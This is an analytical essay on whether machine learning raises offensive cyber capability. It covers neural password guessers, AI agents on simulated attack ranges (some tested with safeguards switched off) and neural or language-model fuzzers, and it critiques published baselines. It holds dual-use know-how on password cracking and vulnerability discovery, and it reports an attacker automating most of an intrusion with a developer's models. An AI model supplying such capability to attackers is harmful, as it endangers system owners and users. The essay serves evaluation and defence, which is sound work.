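# Has machine learning increased offensive cyber capability, and how can its future effect be forecast?

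## What it means to say that AI makes attackers more capable

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems, or to deceive the people who use them, in order to gain access or cause damage. Attackers automated much of this work before they had machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For decades they have had programs that guess passwords, scan networks for exposed machines and feed malformed input to other programs until they fail. Any capability AI contributes is in addition to these tools and the skill of the people who run them.

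Researchers have looked for that contribution for about a decade. An early attempt was PassGAN, a 2017 neural network that learned from leaked passwords to produce likely new ones. At the other end of the period, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into a simulated network that had no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models.)

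In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI gave attackers "capability uplift" in studying their targets and deceiving people, and expected the overall effect to be uneven. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) still found no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI can do in this field. One difficulty is that "more capable" covers several claims that need different evidence.

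### Four claims under one phrase

The claim that AI makes attackers more capable may mean only that a model can do a task that attackers also do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. This result measures what the model can do, but the test involved no attacker and did not compare the model with other tools, so the result does not by itself show what an attacker would gain.

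A stronger claim is that the model does the task better than the best existing tool or method. To test this, researchers must also measure how well an existing tool or method does the task, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

A separate claim is that AI lets people do things they could not do before. This can be true even if the model does not outperform any existing tool. For example, a chatbot that explains a free, twenty-year-old program to a beginner does not advance the state of the art, but it enables the beginner to run the program. Conversely, a model may find flaws that every earlier tool missed but produce output that only experts can use, which makes experts more capable without helping anyone else.

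Finally, the speaker may mean that AI leads to more actual damage. This requires attackers to adopt the technology and defenders to fail to keep up. Events in late 2026 show how far damage can lag behind capability. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that AI was speeding up the search for flaws and large technology providers were fixing hundreds in a single update, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. That finding doesn't establish how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, or what they cost the victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an increase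 in recorded attacks may also come from better detection.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is how much better, faster or cheaper an attacker does with AI than with the best available means without it. It is a difference between two conditions at the same budget, where the budget is the guesses, computing time, money or labour that each side may spend. In symbols:

U(b) = S_AI(b) − S_0(b)

Here b is the budget, S_AI is the success rate with AI, and S_0 is the success rate of the baseline, which is the tool, person or method without the AI under test. Measuring S_AI carefully does not correct for a badly chosen baseline.

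Password guessing is a good illustration because successes are easy to count. A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has copied the stored hashes can test guesses the same way on their own computer, which is called offline guessing. The site cannot lock the thief out after five wrong attempts, so only computing power and time limit the number of guesses.

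Guessing passwords well means trying the likely ones first. The conventional method takes a list of words and leaked passwords and transforms each entry, for example by capitalising it or adding a digit. Experts write these transformations by hand or mine them from data. Practitioners call them Hashcat rules, after a standard password recovery program. A neural password guesser is a neural network that has learned from leaked passwords what people tend to choose, so it needs no explicit rules.

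Suppose now that a researcher tests three methods on 10,000 hashed passwords. All the figures are invented.

| Method (invented figures) | Guesses allowed | Passwords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word list | 10 million | 1,700 |
| Neural password guesser | 1 billion | 3,400 |
| Word list with Hashcat rules | 1 billion | 3,410 |

The neural guesser recovers 3,400 passwords, twice as many as the plain word list but no more than the word list with rules. The plain list is a weak baseline, and it also made only a hundredth as many guesses. Even an equal number of guesses may not make the comparison fair. If the neural network takes ten times as long to produce each guess, it might do much worse in a comparison by hours. Whether to compare by guesses or by hours depends on which of the two limits the attacker.

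Even works that use nearly the same terms measure from different baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses "marginal risk" to mean the threats that the most advanced AI introduces or amplifies "beyond traditional attack methods". Bengio and colleagues use the term for the increase over the risk that "existing models or other technologies" already pose. By that last definition, each new model may add very little risk because its predecessor was almost as good, even if ten releases together add a lot compared with a world without AI. A company deciding whether to release a model has reason to look at the risk added by that model, while a government that wants to know what has changed since 2020 needs the total.

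### What improves, and who does the work

Attackers become more capable when they can carry out attacks that nobody could before, or when their attacks succeed more often, run faster, cost less, hit more targets at once or require less skill. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish mainly between "capability uplift", where better skills let more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", where attacks become faster and more numerous. In 2025 they judged that AI mostly added speed and scale. The official British view in late 2026 is similar. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without changing their goals. According to Martin, the agency's November warning described the weaknesses under attack as neither new nor novel.

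Such gains can still do harm. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that high costs have long limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups, since finding one unknown flaw can take months of expert research. If the cost falls far enough, attackers will carry out attacks that were not worthwhile before.

The argument holds only if AI lowers the cost of a step that was holding attackers back. An attack is a sequence of steps, called the attack chain. A common version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven: studying the target, preparing the means of attack, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing a foothold, controlling it remotely, and acting on the final objective. Making an already cheap step cheaper changes little, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the bottlenecks in each chain, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of relative cost.

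The fair comparison for measuring AI's effect depends on who carries out the attack. When a person attacks with a model's help, the comparison is with the same kind of person without the model. Researchers test this in uplift studies, where some participants have the AI and others have only, say, the internet. An agent is a language model that runs tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. When an agent works alone, the comparison is with a conventional automatic tool or a professional doing the same job.

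Real cases often fall between the two. Bengio and colleagues cite an intrusion, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which the attacker used the developer's models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort and left the critical decisions to people. Even in tests of full autonomy, somebody has usually chosen the target and provided the initial access. In the attacks that AISI simulates, for example, the agent starts with access to the network.

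### Software flaws, and the tests that stand in for attacks

Besides passwords, the usual way into a system is a flaw in its software. Fuzzing, the main conventional method of finding such flaws automatically, generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to the software and records which ones make it fail. A flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, and it is valuable to attackers because no repair exists yet. Finding one is only part of an attack, since many flaws cause nothing worse than a crash.

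Researchers can't responsibly test an AI's hacking ability on real victims, so they use substitutes. One is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained hacking exercise that the player solves by recovering a hidden string. CTFs are cheap and give a clear score, but they differ enormously in difficulty. One AI system that Bengio and colleagues mention finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved none of the tasks in the professional-level PlaidCTF.

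A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can safely run a many-step attack. It is closer to a real attack than a test of a single skill, because the agent has to combine different skills and keep track of where it is. A test is saturated when nearly every model scores full marks, so testers can no longer use it to tell the models apart. After seeing how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview performed on ranges without defences, AISI expected those ranges to become saturated.

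Scores on all these tests depend on the scaffold and the token budget as well as the model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and a better one can bring out abilities that an earlier test missed. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing used, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the token budget is reported with it.

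Even with the budget fixed, saying that a model "can do it" leaves out how often it succeeds and how far it gets on average. The US standards agency NIST gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the 32-step range, The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average.

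### Questions to put to any claim

Five questions bring most of these difficulties to the surface.

- Compared with what? The rival should be the best conventional tool, set up as its expert users would set it up, or a competent person. "Better than no AI" and "better than last year's AI" are separate findings.
- At what budget? Both sides need the same guesses, hours, money or tokens, and readers need the number of attempts, because one success in ten and ten in ten both support the statement that the model succeeded.
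- On whose data? A model that met the test questions during training will score too high, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges. It also matters what the model could see. Results from tests that hand over a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot read, as Bengio and colleagues note.
- With which model? The answer should include the version, the scaffold and whether safeguards were on. It also needs a date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks; in April AISI reported the first model to complete The Last Ones.
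- Against what defence? That range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI could not say for sure whether the same model would succeed against a well-defended system.

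## Choosing the baseline and budget for neural password guessers

PassGAN has the best-documented record against conventional tools of any neural password guesser. The paper appeared in 2017 and had been heavily revised by 2019. Practitioners tested the program, and in 2023 the press rediscovered it and described it as a threat to everyone's passwords. The paper includes enough raw counts to check most of the claims made for the program.

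### Four ways of producing guesses

Hashcat applies each rule to each word in a list, so ten million words and 77 rules yield at most 770 million guesses. The attack then ends unless the attacker adds words or rules. The attacker also decides which words and rules come first.

A Markov model builds each guess one character at a time and chooses every character according to the few before it. After "123", for example, the likeliest next character is "4". The model multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of a whole password of n characters:

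P(c₁c₂…cₙ) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | the k characters before cₙ)

Because k is small and fixed, the model can't connect the end of a long password with its beginning.

A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, cuts passwords into blocks. It learns how often people use each template, such as six letters followed by three digits, and how often they fill a block in a particular way:

P(monkey123) = P(six letters, three digits) × P(monkey | six letters) × P(123 | three digits)

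The grammar can pair "monkey" with digits that never followed it in the training data. Its weakness is that it treats the blocks as independent.

A neural guesser doesn't need a fixed window or fixed templates. Sequential networks still generate passwords one character at a time, but each choice can depend on all the characters before it. They also give every complete password a probability, so an attacker can try the most likely ones first. Melicher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published one such network, FLA, in 2016.

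*PassGAN* (Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues, 2017) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces strings, another tries to tell them from real leaked passwords, and the competition improves both. The finished generator attaches no probabilities to its guesses, so it can't sort them exactly by likelihood, although likely passwords tend to appear early. It also produces many duplicates. In the 2017 experiments, ten billion outputs contained only 529 million different strings.

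### How to read a guessing curve

A guessing curve plots the share of passwords matched against the number of guesses made. The horizontal scale usually runs in tenfold steps. If pᵢ is the share of accounts that use the i-th guess, and no guess occurs twice, the height of the curve after G guesses is

s(G) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_G

A perfect guesser would try the most common passwords first, so its curve of matches against guesses would be steepest at the start. Real guessers also match the easy passwords early, so their curves flatten too. In 2017, PassGAN was tested on RockYou passwords that were not in its training data. It matched 2.7% of them after 11 million different guesses, 8.2% after 80 million and 17.3% after 529 million. Increasing the guesses more than sixfold, from 80 million to 529 million, only about doubled the matches.

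Password guessers can be compared by how many passwords each matches within the same guess budget, or by how many guesses each needs to match the same number of passwords. The second comparison is closer to the effort an attack takes. The two can leave very different impressions, because where the curve of matches against guesses is flat, a small difference in matches corresponds to a huge difference in guesses. The curves of two guessers can also cross, so a statement that one beats the other means little without the budget.

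### What PassGAN was up against

RockYou was a gaming company whose users' 32.6 million passwords leaked in readable form in 2009. Hitaj and colleagues kept those of ten characters or fewer, trained on 80% of them and tested on the remaining 5.9 million. For a second test they used 43.4 million distinct passwords from a leak at LinkedIn. LinkedIn's passwords had leaked as hashes, so this set contains only the ones that somebody had already cracked with conventional tools, which favours those tools in the comparison.

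In 2017, PassGAN was tested against two Hashcat rule sets, Best64 and gen2, and the SpiderLabs rules for John the Ripper, the other standard password recovery program. Both programs used the same RockYou training passwords as PassGAN. The 2017 abstract calls the result "competitive", within a factor of two of Hashcat's rules. How well PassGAN compares depends on which passwords one counts.

| Share of the RockYou test set matched (2017 version) | PassGAN, 529 million different guesses | Best64, 441 million different guesses |
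|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 46.9% | 76.8% |
| Different passwords | 26.9% | 56.4% |
| Different passwords absent from the training data | 17.3% | 31.8% |

The widely repeated figure, 46.9%, comes from the first row. It counts a password once for every account that used it and includes passwords that were already in the training data. An attacker would find those by trying the training list itself, as Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge, so the last row is the fairest. Best64 does much better in every row, with fewer guesses.

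PassGAN matched about twice as many new passwords as the SpiderLabs rules. But John the Ripper had produced some 60 billion guesses with those rules, and the researchers randomly sampled 529 million of them to match PassGAN's total. Random sampling removes any advantage of trying good guesses first, and an attacker limited to 529 million guesses wouldn't choose them at random.

In the 2019 version, the researchers let PassGAN generate far more guesses, added FLA to the comparison, and shifted the argument from matches per guess to total matches. They wrote that PassGAN could always reach the same number of matches as its rivals, though it needed more guesses, and they considered the extra guesses negligible beside the benefits. But by their own counts, Best64 matched more than twice as many of the new RockYou passwords at a nearly equal budget. PassGAN matched 298,608 with 356 million different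 guesses, while Best64 matched 630,068 with 362 million.

### Recomputing the headline

The best-known claim in the 2019 version is that Best64 and PassGAN together matched 51% to 73% more passwords than Best64 alone. Hitaj and colleagues ran Best64 first and then tried PassGAN's guesses on the remaining passwords.

| 2019 version | RockYou | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by Best64 | about 630,000 | about 7.2 million |
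| Left over | 1,348,300 | 33,394,178 |
| Then matched by PassGAN | 320,365 | 5,262,427 |
| PassGAN's addition, relative to Best64's matches | 51% | 73% |
| PassGAN's addition, relative to the leftovers | 24% | 16% |
| Matched by the two together | 48% | about 31% |

Both ways of stating PassGAN's gain are arithmetically correct, but the headline figure divides the gain by the number of passwords the baseline matched, so it rises when the baseline does badly. On LinkedIn, PassGAN recovered a smaller share of the passwords Best64 had missed than it did on RockYou. The headline figure for LinkedIn is still higher, because Best64 had matched only 18% of the passwords there, compared with 32% on RockYou.

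Other percentages in the paper don't match its counts, and the errors make PassGAN look better than it was. The introduction to the 2019 version gives PassGAN's match rates as 34.6% for RockYou and 34.2% for LinkedIn, but the counts yield 34.2% and 21.9%. The 2017 version states that Best64 matched 54% more passwords than PassGAN. By the strictest count, PassGAN matched 54% *as many* as Best64, so Best64 matched 84% more.

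Later writers made the headline claim even stronger. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (Yu, 2022) reports that PassGAN and Hashcat together matched 51% to 73% of the passwords, but the true figures are 48% and about 31%. Dark Reading's *PassGAN*, a news report on the 2017 version, said that 47% of the passwords PassGAN generated would have worked. The 47% was the share of test accounts whose passwords PassGAN guessed. About one in 635 of its distinct guesses matched any password in the test set.

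*PassGAN and Hashcat* (Treffers, 2025), a student thesis at Leiden, contains the same confusion. It repeated the RockYou combination with a newer implementation of PassGAN. Best64 matched 31.7% of the test passwords, almost exactly as before, but the combination reached only 39%, compared with 48% in the original. The thesis compares PassGAN's 10.8% of the passwords Best64 missed with "51%" in the original, but the corresponding original figure is 24%. As with several results on fuzzing and flaw detection, the published gain shrank on repetition, though differences in method explain some of the shrinkage here. Treffers generated about 1.1 billion different guesses, against roughly 7 billion in the original by his count, and trained on 70% of the data. He also seems to have left passwords longer than ten characters in the test set, which a generator limited to ten could never match.

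### The objections from people who crack passwords

PassGAN's seven billion guesses were about nineteen times as many as Best64 had used. Best64 needed roughly 570 guesses per match, and PassGAN then needed about 22,000 for each match it added. Every method needs more guesses per match once the easy passwords are gone, so the difference alone doesn't count against PassGAN. Measuring what PassGAN contributed would require giving another conventional method seven billion guesses at the same passwords Best64 had left unmatched.

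Matt Weir, who introduced grammar-based guessing in 2009, made this point within weeks of the PassGAN paper's first version. In *Re: 'PassGAN: A Deep Learning Approach'*, a post to the john-users mailing list, Weir (2017) complained that the paper combined Best64 with PassGAN but with no other mode of attack. He also found the SpiderLabs rules an odd choice, since John the Ripper has a default set. He judged from the two papers that the Carnegie Mellon network was much more effective than PassGAN, but he could not test this because he knew of no public PassGAN code.

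Best64 is also a small rule set, with only 77 rules. Hitaj and colleagues defended it as widely used in the literature and tuned over the years on data that included RockYou and LinkedIn. That is a reasonable argument for the quality of the rules, but not for using so few. They also counted it among PassGAN's advantages that the network can keep producing new guesses practically without limit, whereas rules run out. Best64 ran out because it has so few rules. Hashcat also comes with larger sets. With the same ten million training passwords, PasswordPro's 3,120 rules would produce about 31 billion guesses, and generated2's 65,117 rules would produce about 650 billion. Many of those guesses would be poor, but either set could have filled a budget of seven billion guesses several times over.

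The security company Coalfire later ran a test closer to working practice. In *Baselining PassGAN* (2020), the penetration tester Aaron Jones describes attacking 207,683 hashes of real users' passwords with six word lists, and then with the output of four guessing tools that he tried to train on each list. Every attack also used a large rule set. A grammar-based guesser was the best of the four tools. PassGAN took 10 to 12 hours to train and sometimes as long to generate guesses, which it supplied too slowly to keep even one graphics card busy. A word list with rules took about 20 minutes and recovered far more passwords.

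Jones's test was not rigorous. He had to assemble his own version of PassGAN, left all the tools on their default settings and recorded running times only roughly. But the difference between 20 minutes and most of a day is too large for rough timing to explain.

Even a large public rule set understates what an expert can do. A 2015 study by Ur and colleagues compared professional password crackers with automatic guessers run on stock settings. *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength via Deep Learning* (Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues, 2020) reports that the professionals did far better because they used private word lists and rules and wrote new rules during the attack. The 2015 study predates the neural guessers, so it doesn't show how a professional would compare with them, but it suggests that a network that only matches Best64 is some way behind the attackers who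 matter most.

Hitaj and colleagues argued that a neural guesser's speed matters less than the number of extra passwords it matches. An attacker can run fast rule-based tools first to collect the easy passwords, then use the network on the rest. This argument is sound for an attacker who has exhausted the fast tools, but in the published experiment the attacker had exhausted only one small rule set.

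### Why the speed of the hash matters

Whether slow, careful guessing pays depends on a choice made by the website that stored the passwords. Each guess has to be generated and then hashed. If the two steps run side by side, the slower one sets the pace, and the number of guesses in time t is

N = t × min(generation rate, hashing rate)

Some hash functions are very fast, and Hitaj and colleagues mention tools that check billions of guesses a second. Others are slow by design. With bcrypt, introduced in the 1990s, a site can raise the computing needed for each guess as hardware improves. The following figures for one day's work are invented, and assume that a network generates a million guesses a second and that rules always generate guesses as fast as they can be hashed.

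| Hash (invented figures) | Hashes per second | Guesses in a day, rules | Guesses in a day, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 billion | 864 trillion | 86 billion |
| Slow | 10,000 | 864 million | 864 million |

Against the fast hash, the network makes one guess for every 10,000 that the rules make, so its guesses would have to be far more likely to be correct to compensate. Against the slow hash, hashing limits the speed of both methods. Generating the guesses then adds no time, and the method with the better list of 864 million guesses cracks more passwords.

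Sites usually also add a salt, a random string stored with each account and hashed together with the password. The attacker has to hash every guess separately for each account. With 10,000 accounts, a day of guessing against the slow hash allows only 86,400 guesses per account.

Hitaj and colleagues propose generating a neural network's guesses in advance and storing them. They envisaged several billion guesses, which an attack on a fast hash would use up in a few seconds. Pasquini and colleagues point out that attacks can quickly pass a trillion guesses, which is too many to store. They also observe that hardly anyone outside research uses the earlier neural guessers, because they are so slow.

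Pasquini and colleagues' own design puts the network inside the conventional tool. Most rules suit only some words. People add digits to a name, for instance, and repeat a short word more readily than a long one. The researchers trained a network to predict which rules are likely to turn each word into a real password, and then applied only those. On average it selected about 10 to 15% of the 3,120 PasswordPro rules, and the attack matched nearly as many passwords as the full set with about a tenth of the guesses. This reduction is most valuable against a slow hash, and they report that choosing the rules hardly slows the attack. Because the word list and rules were the same with and without the network, this is a cleaner measurement of uplift than anything in the PassGAN paper.

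### The scare of 2023

In 2023 the consumer website Home Security Heroes ran more than 15.6 million passwords through PassGAN and concluded that it could crack 51% of common passwords in a minute, according to TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Instantly Crack Simple Passwords With AI*. Some outlets went further, such as ExtremeTech, which dropped the word "common" from its headline, *AI Can Now Crack Most Passwords in Less Than a Minute* (2023).

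A cracking time alone doesn't show whether a neural guesser is better than other methods, because the time also depends on the hash and the hardware, and any method cracks very short passwords quickly. At ten billion guesses a second, a program that tries every combination of the 95 printable ASCII characters gets through all six-character passwords in about 74 seconds.

Dan Goodin, security editor of the technology site Ars Technica, quickly responded that PassGAN was "mostly hype", according to Tom's Guide's *PassGAN AI can crack your passwords in seconds*. He quoted Jeremi Gosney, an engineer at Yahoo, who said that conventional tools would crack 80% of passwords like RockYou's within a few hours. This comparison does not match budgets either, since it sets a few hours against a minute without specifying the hash. Better evidence for Goodin's verdict was already in the paper, where Best64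 matched twice as many passwords as PassGAN with the same number of guesses.

The LessWrong essay *humans are insecure password generators* argues that the debunkers missed the point, because PassGAN's makers weren't trying to break into accounts. That is fair to the makers, who presented their work as a way to learn how guessable real passwords are, but it doesn't show whether PassGAN guesses better than other tools. The essay also says that neural networks work through passwords from the most to the least likely, which is true of FLA but not of PassGAN.

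### A test under equal conditions

Published results for neural password guessers were hard to compare because each team prepared its data differently, allowed different password lengths and made different numbers of guesses. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt six of these networks and ran them under the same conditions. They used eight leaked datasets from English-speaking, Russian, Chinese and Italian services, and up to 500 million guesses per run. The experiments took more than 15,000 hours of computing.

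With 500 million guesses and passwords of up to 12 characters, FLA, the oldest of the six models, matched the most test passwords, 49.2% on average. PassGPT, a 2023 network with the same architecture as the language model GPT-2, matched 37.2%. The other four matched less than 15% each, with PassGAN lowest at 8.9%. These rates aren't comparable with those in the PassGAN paper, because Hitaj and colleagues removed from the test any password that was also in the training data, which excludes the most common ones, whereas Corrias and colleagues kept such passwords in the test and removed them from the training data.

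Corrias and colleagues also ran Hashcat with a rule set called Unicorn, John the Ripper, a Markov model and a grammar. Hashcat beat every network except FLA on the two smallest datasets but fell behind on larger ones. On average, the four best learned methods did better than the rules. The researchers conclude that the best neural models surpass traditional tools, and that those tools have probably reached their limit.

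The ranking of the networks looks solid, but the decline of the rules on large datasets may be partly due to how the test cut them off. Hashcat applies all its rules to one word before moving to the next, and the researchers took its first 500 million guesses, so with a long word list they tested only some of the words. They sampled John the Ripper's guesses at random, much as Hitaj and colleagues had done. Corrias and colleagues themselves suggest that the cutoff explains the decline. An experienced user with a fixed budget would put the most common words first and choose fewer rules, so that the attack covered the list.

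The grammar, which had no such handicap, finished only a few percentage points behind FLA on LinkedIn and 000webhost, the two hardest datasets. On the other six, it nearly matched FLA in the early guesses, then fell further behind. This 2009 method is therefore a stronger baseline for the best neural guesser than the rule sets used in most neural papers.

MAYA gives each guesser the same number of guesses but does not count the time taken to produce them. For FLA, Corrias and colleagues generated every password above a certain probability, sorted the results and kept the 500 million most probable, and the score leaves out all of that work. Against a fast hash, 500 million guesses can be hashed in less than a second. The ranking therefore applies to attacks on slow hashes, where 500 million guesses is a realistic limit and the preparation is worth the time.

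The same experiments help interpret the well-known result of combining PassGAN with another guesser. Corrias and colleagues merged the networks' guesses in pairs and measured the gain over the better member of each pair. Among the four weak networks, merging added 18% to 30%. FLA gained little from any partner because it had already found most of what the others found. Two mediocre guessers that work differently usually complement each other, so a large gain from combining them is poor evidence that either is good.

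An attacker rarely has training data from the site under attack, and the networks match far fewer passwords when trained on data from another site. FLA matched 45.5% of passwords from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, after training on Taobao's own leak, but only 18.7% after training on RockYou. PassGPT's match rate fell from 30.8% to 13.7%.

### PassGPT+ and its Hashcat baseline

The newest neural password guesser, *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026), starts from the published version of GPT-2, which had already learned from ordinary text, whereas PassGPT started from an untrained network. Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari trained GPT-2 further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords and tested it on 2.4 million RockYou passwords that were absent from the training data.

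| Guesses | PassGAN | PassGPT | Hashcat | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.092% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.38% | 0.50% | 0.69% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 2.04% | 4.25% | 4.65% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | 6.73% | 19.37% | not given | 22.53% |

PassGPT+ overtakes Hashcat somewhere between 100,000 and a million guesses and is about a fifth ahead at ten million. The model had also learned more than the habits of one site's users, since it matched 17.7% of passwords from a separate collection, published in 2020, from which the researchers had removed everything in RockYou.

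The Hashcat column is a weak baseline. Anand and colleagues refer to the Best64 rules but don't name the word list, and they sampled Hashcat's output instead of taking its guesses in a chosen order. The column stops at ten million guesses, although the headline result is at 100 million and Best64 can produce several times that many from a list as long as RockYou's. In the 2019 PassGAN experiments, Best64 matched 31.8% of new RockYou passwords with 362 million guesses. The test sets differ, so this doesn't show that Best64 would beat PassGPT+, but it makes Hashcat's result at 100 million guesses the most interesting one missing from the table. Even this weak baseline outperformed PassGPT at every budget where the table reports both.

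The comparison also omits any grammar-based guesser and FLA, which MAYA had found well ahead of PassGPT a year earlier. The figures for the rival networks come from their own papers, not from new runs under shared conditions. Comparing PassGPT+ with PassGPT doesn't isolate the benefit of GPT-2's language training, because PassGPT+ is also larger and was trained for three passes over the data instead of one. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they ran each experiment only once. Their result supports the claim that PassGPT+ improves on PassGPT, but they didn't test whether it improves on the best alternative way of cracking passwords.

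### Guessing one person's password

All these experiments simulate trawling, in which the attacker wants as many passwords as possible and doesn't care whose they are. In a targeted attack, the attacker uses personal details, such as a name or a birth date, to guess one person's password. Corrias and colleagues left targeted attacks out of MAYA, but note that researchers are paying them more attention because they have become more effective. Hitaj and colleagues had already suggested that a GAN could use personal keywords.

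Targeted guessing changes both the budget and the baseline. The budget can be far smaller, especially when the attacker has no stolen hashes and must try passwords on the live site. Yu cites a million guesses as a reasonable upper limit for such an online attack, and many sites lock an account after a handful of failures. With so few guesses, their order matters far more than the speed of generating them, which should suit a good neural model. The baseline has to receive the same personal information as the neural model. A network given the victim's birthday will beat a word list without it, but most of that advantage could come from the birthday rather than the model.

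## Re-running published results on fuzzing, flaw detection and ciphers

Researchers have built specialised neural networks not only to guess passwords but also to steer fuzzers, find vulnerable code and look for weaknesses in ciphers, the algorithms that encrypt data. In fuzzing and flaw detection, the gains were much smaller in later tests than first published. The gains in cryptanalysis, or breaking ciphers, held up better, and in 2026 a general-purpose language model improved on the best published attacks against several ciphers.

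### Fuzzers guided by a neural network

A fuzzer such as AFL randomly changes some of the bytes in a few sample inputs and runs the target program on the results. If an input triggers a jump between two blocks of code, called an edge, that no earlier input triggered, the fuzzer keeps that input and changes it further. Fuzzers try to cover as many edges as possible because flaws are too rare to guide the search.

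Random changes waste effort when a branch depends on one or two bytes of a long file. Programs also switch abruptly from one branch to another, so a fuzzer can't measure how close an input is to reaching a new one. In *NEUZZ*, She, Pei and colleagues (2018) proposed learning which bytes matter. They trained a neural network to predict, from an input's bytes, which edges the program would reach. The network's output changes smoothly, so they could compute a gradient for each edge and byte, which measures how strongly the byte affects the prediction. NEUZZ then concentrates its changes on the bytes with the largest gradients. The technique is known as neural program smoothing.

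In 24-hour runs on ten programs, NEUZZ covered three times as many edges as any of ten other fuzzers and found 31 previously unknown bugs. A successor, *MTFuzz* (2020), also learned to predict how close an input had come to an unexplored edge. Its reported coverage was two to three times that of NEUZZ and four other fuzzers.

In 2022 Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, tested NEUZZ and MTFuzz on 28 programs, averaging five runs of 24 hours each. NEUZZ covered 10.5% more edges than AFL, and MTFuzz 8.9% more. The original test had used only ten programs, with no explanation of how they were chosen, and had counted edges in an unusual way. For the program bison, AFL's result was 10,374 by the standard count and 308 by the original test's count. Wu and colleagues still found the gradients promising. With a better choice of edges and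 bytes, their own variant covered 43% more edges than NEUZZ.

A year later, *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) reported the harshest re-test. The researchers ran each fuzzer 30 times for 24 hours on each of 23 programs, almost two years of running time per fuzzer, but left out MTFuzz. AFL beat NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. AFL++, a successor to AFL that incorporates many improvements from research, did best overall. The researchers also wrote an improved version of NEUZZ, which did better than the original, but standard fuzzers still almost always beat it.

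NEUZZ's developers disputed this result. In *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, She, Pei and colleagues (2024) attributed it to four errors, including a faulty start-up of the fuzzer and mistakes in collecting the training data and the results. If they are right, the score of 20 to 3 is unreliable, and a modest lead over AFL, as Wu and colleagues found, is more plausible. The developers' own re-run covered four programs with five runs each and compared NEUZZ only with plain AFL, so it doesn't show whether NEUZZ can beat AFL++, the tool a practitioner would now use.

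### Fuzzers that use language models

AFL++ is a strong baseline for newer fuzzers. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) compared it with AFL and LibFuzzer in one-hour runs, and AFL++ reached the highest branch coverage, ties included, on 18 of 25 programs. Several fuzzers that use language models now beat it.

*Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) presents G²FUZZ, in which a language model writes small programs that produce valid files in complicated formats, and AFL++ then mutates those files. Because G²FUZZ runs inside AFL++, comparing it with plain AFL++ comes close to isolating the model's contribution. With GPT-4, G²FUZZ found more distinct bugs than any other fuzzer tested.

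*SDLLMFuzz* (2026) compares three set-ups given the same hardware and time: plain AFL++, AFL++ with starting inputs written by a model, and a full system in which the model also receives feedback from the runs. After 24 hours, the full system had found the most bugs on average and varied least between runs. It still led at 48 hours.

How much a language model helps a fuzzer depends on the program being tested. The fuzzer in *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (2025) beat AFL++ by a statistically significant margin over ten runs per program. But on a speed test for encryption software, it improved coverage by less than 1%, and neither fuzzer found a bug. The language model helps by generating validly structured input, and this program calculates heavily but reads little input of that kind.

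*ELFuzz* (2025) reports a gain over a narrower group of fuzzers, those that build inputs from scratch. Part of its evidence comes from artificially inserted bugs, which may differ from natural ones, but it also found previously unknown bugs in real software. Language models have improved the results of the best conventional fuzzer on programs that read structured files, so the sceptical conclusion about neural program smoothing doesn't extend to them.

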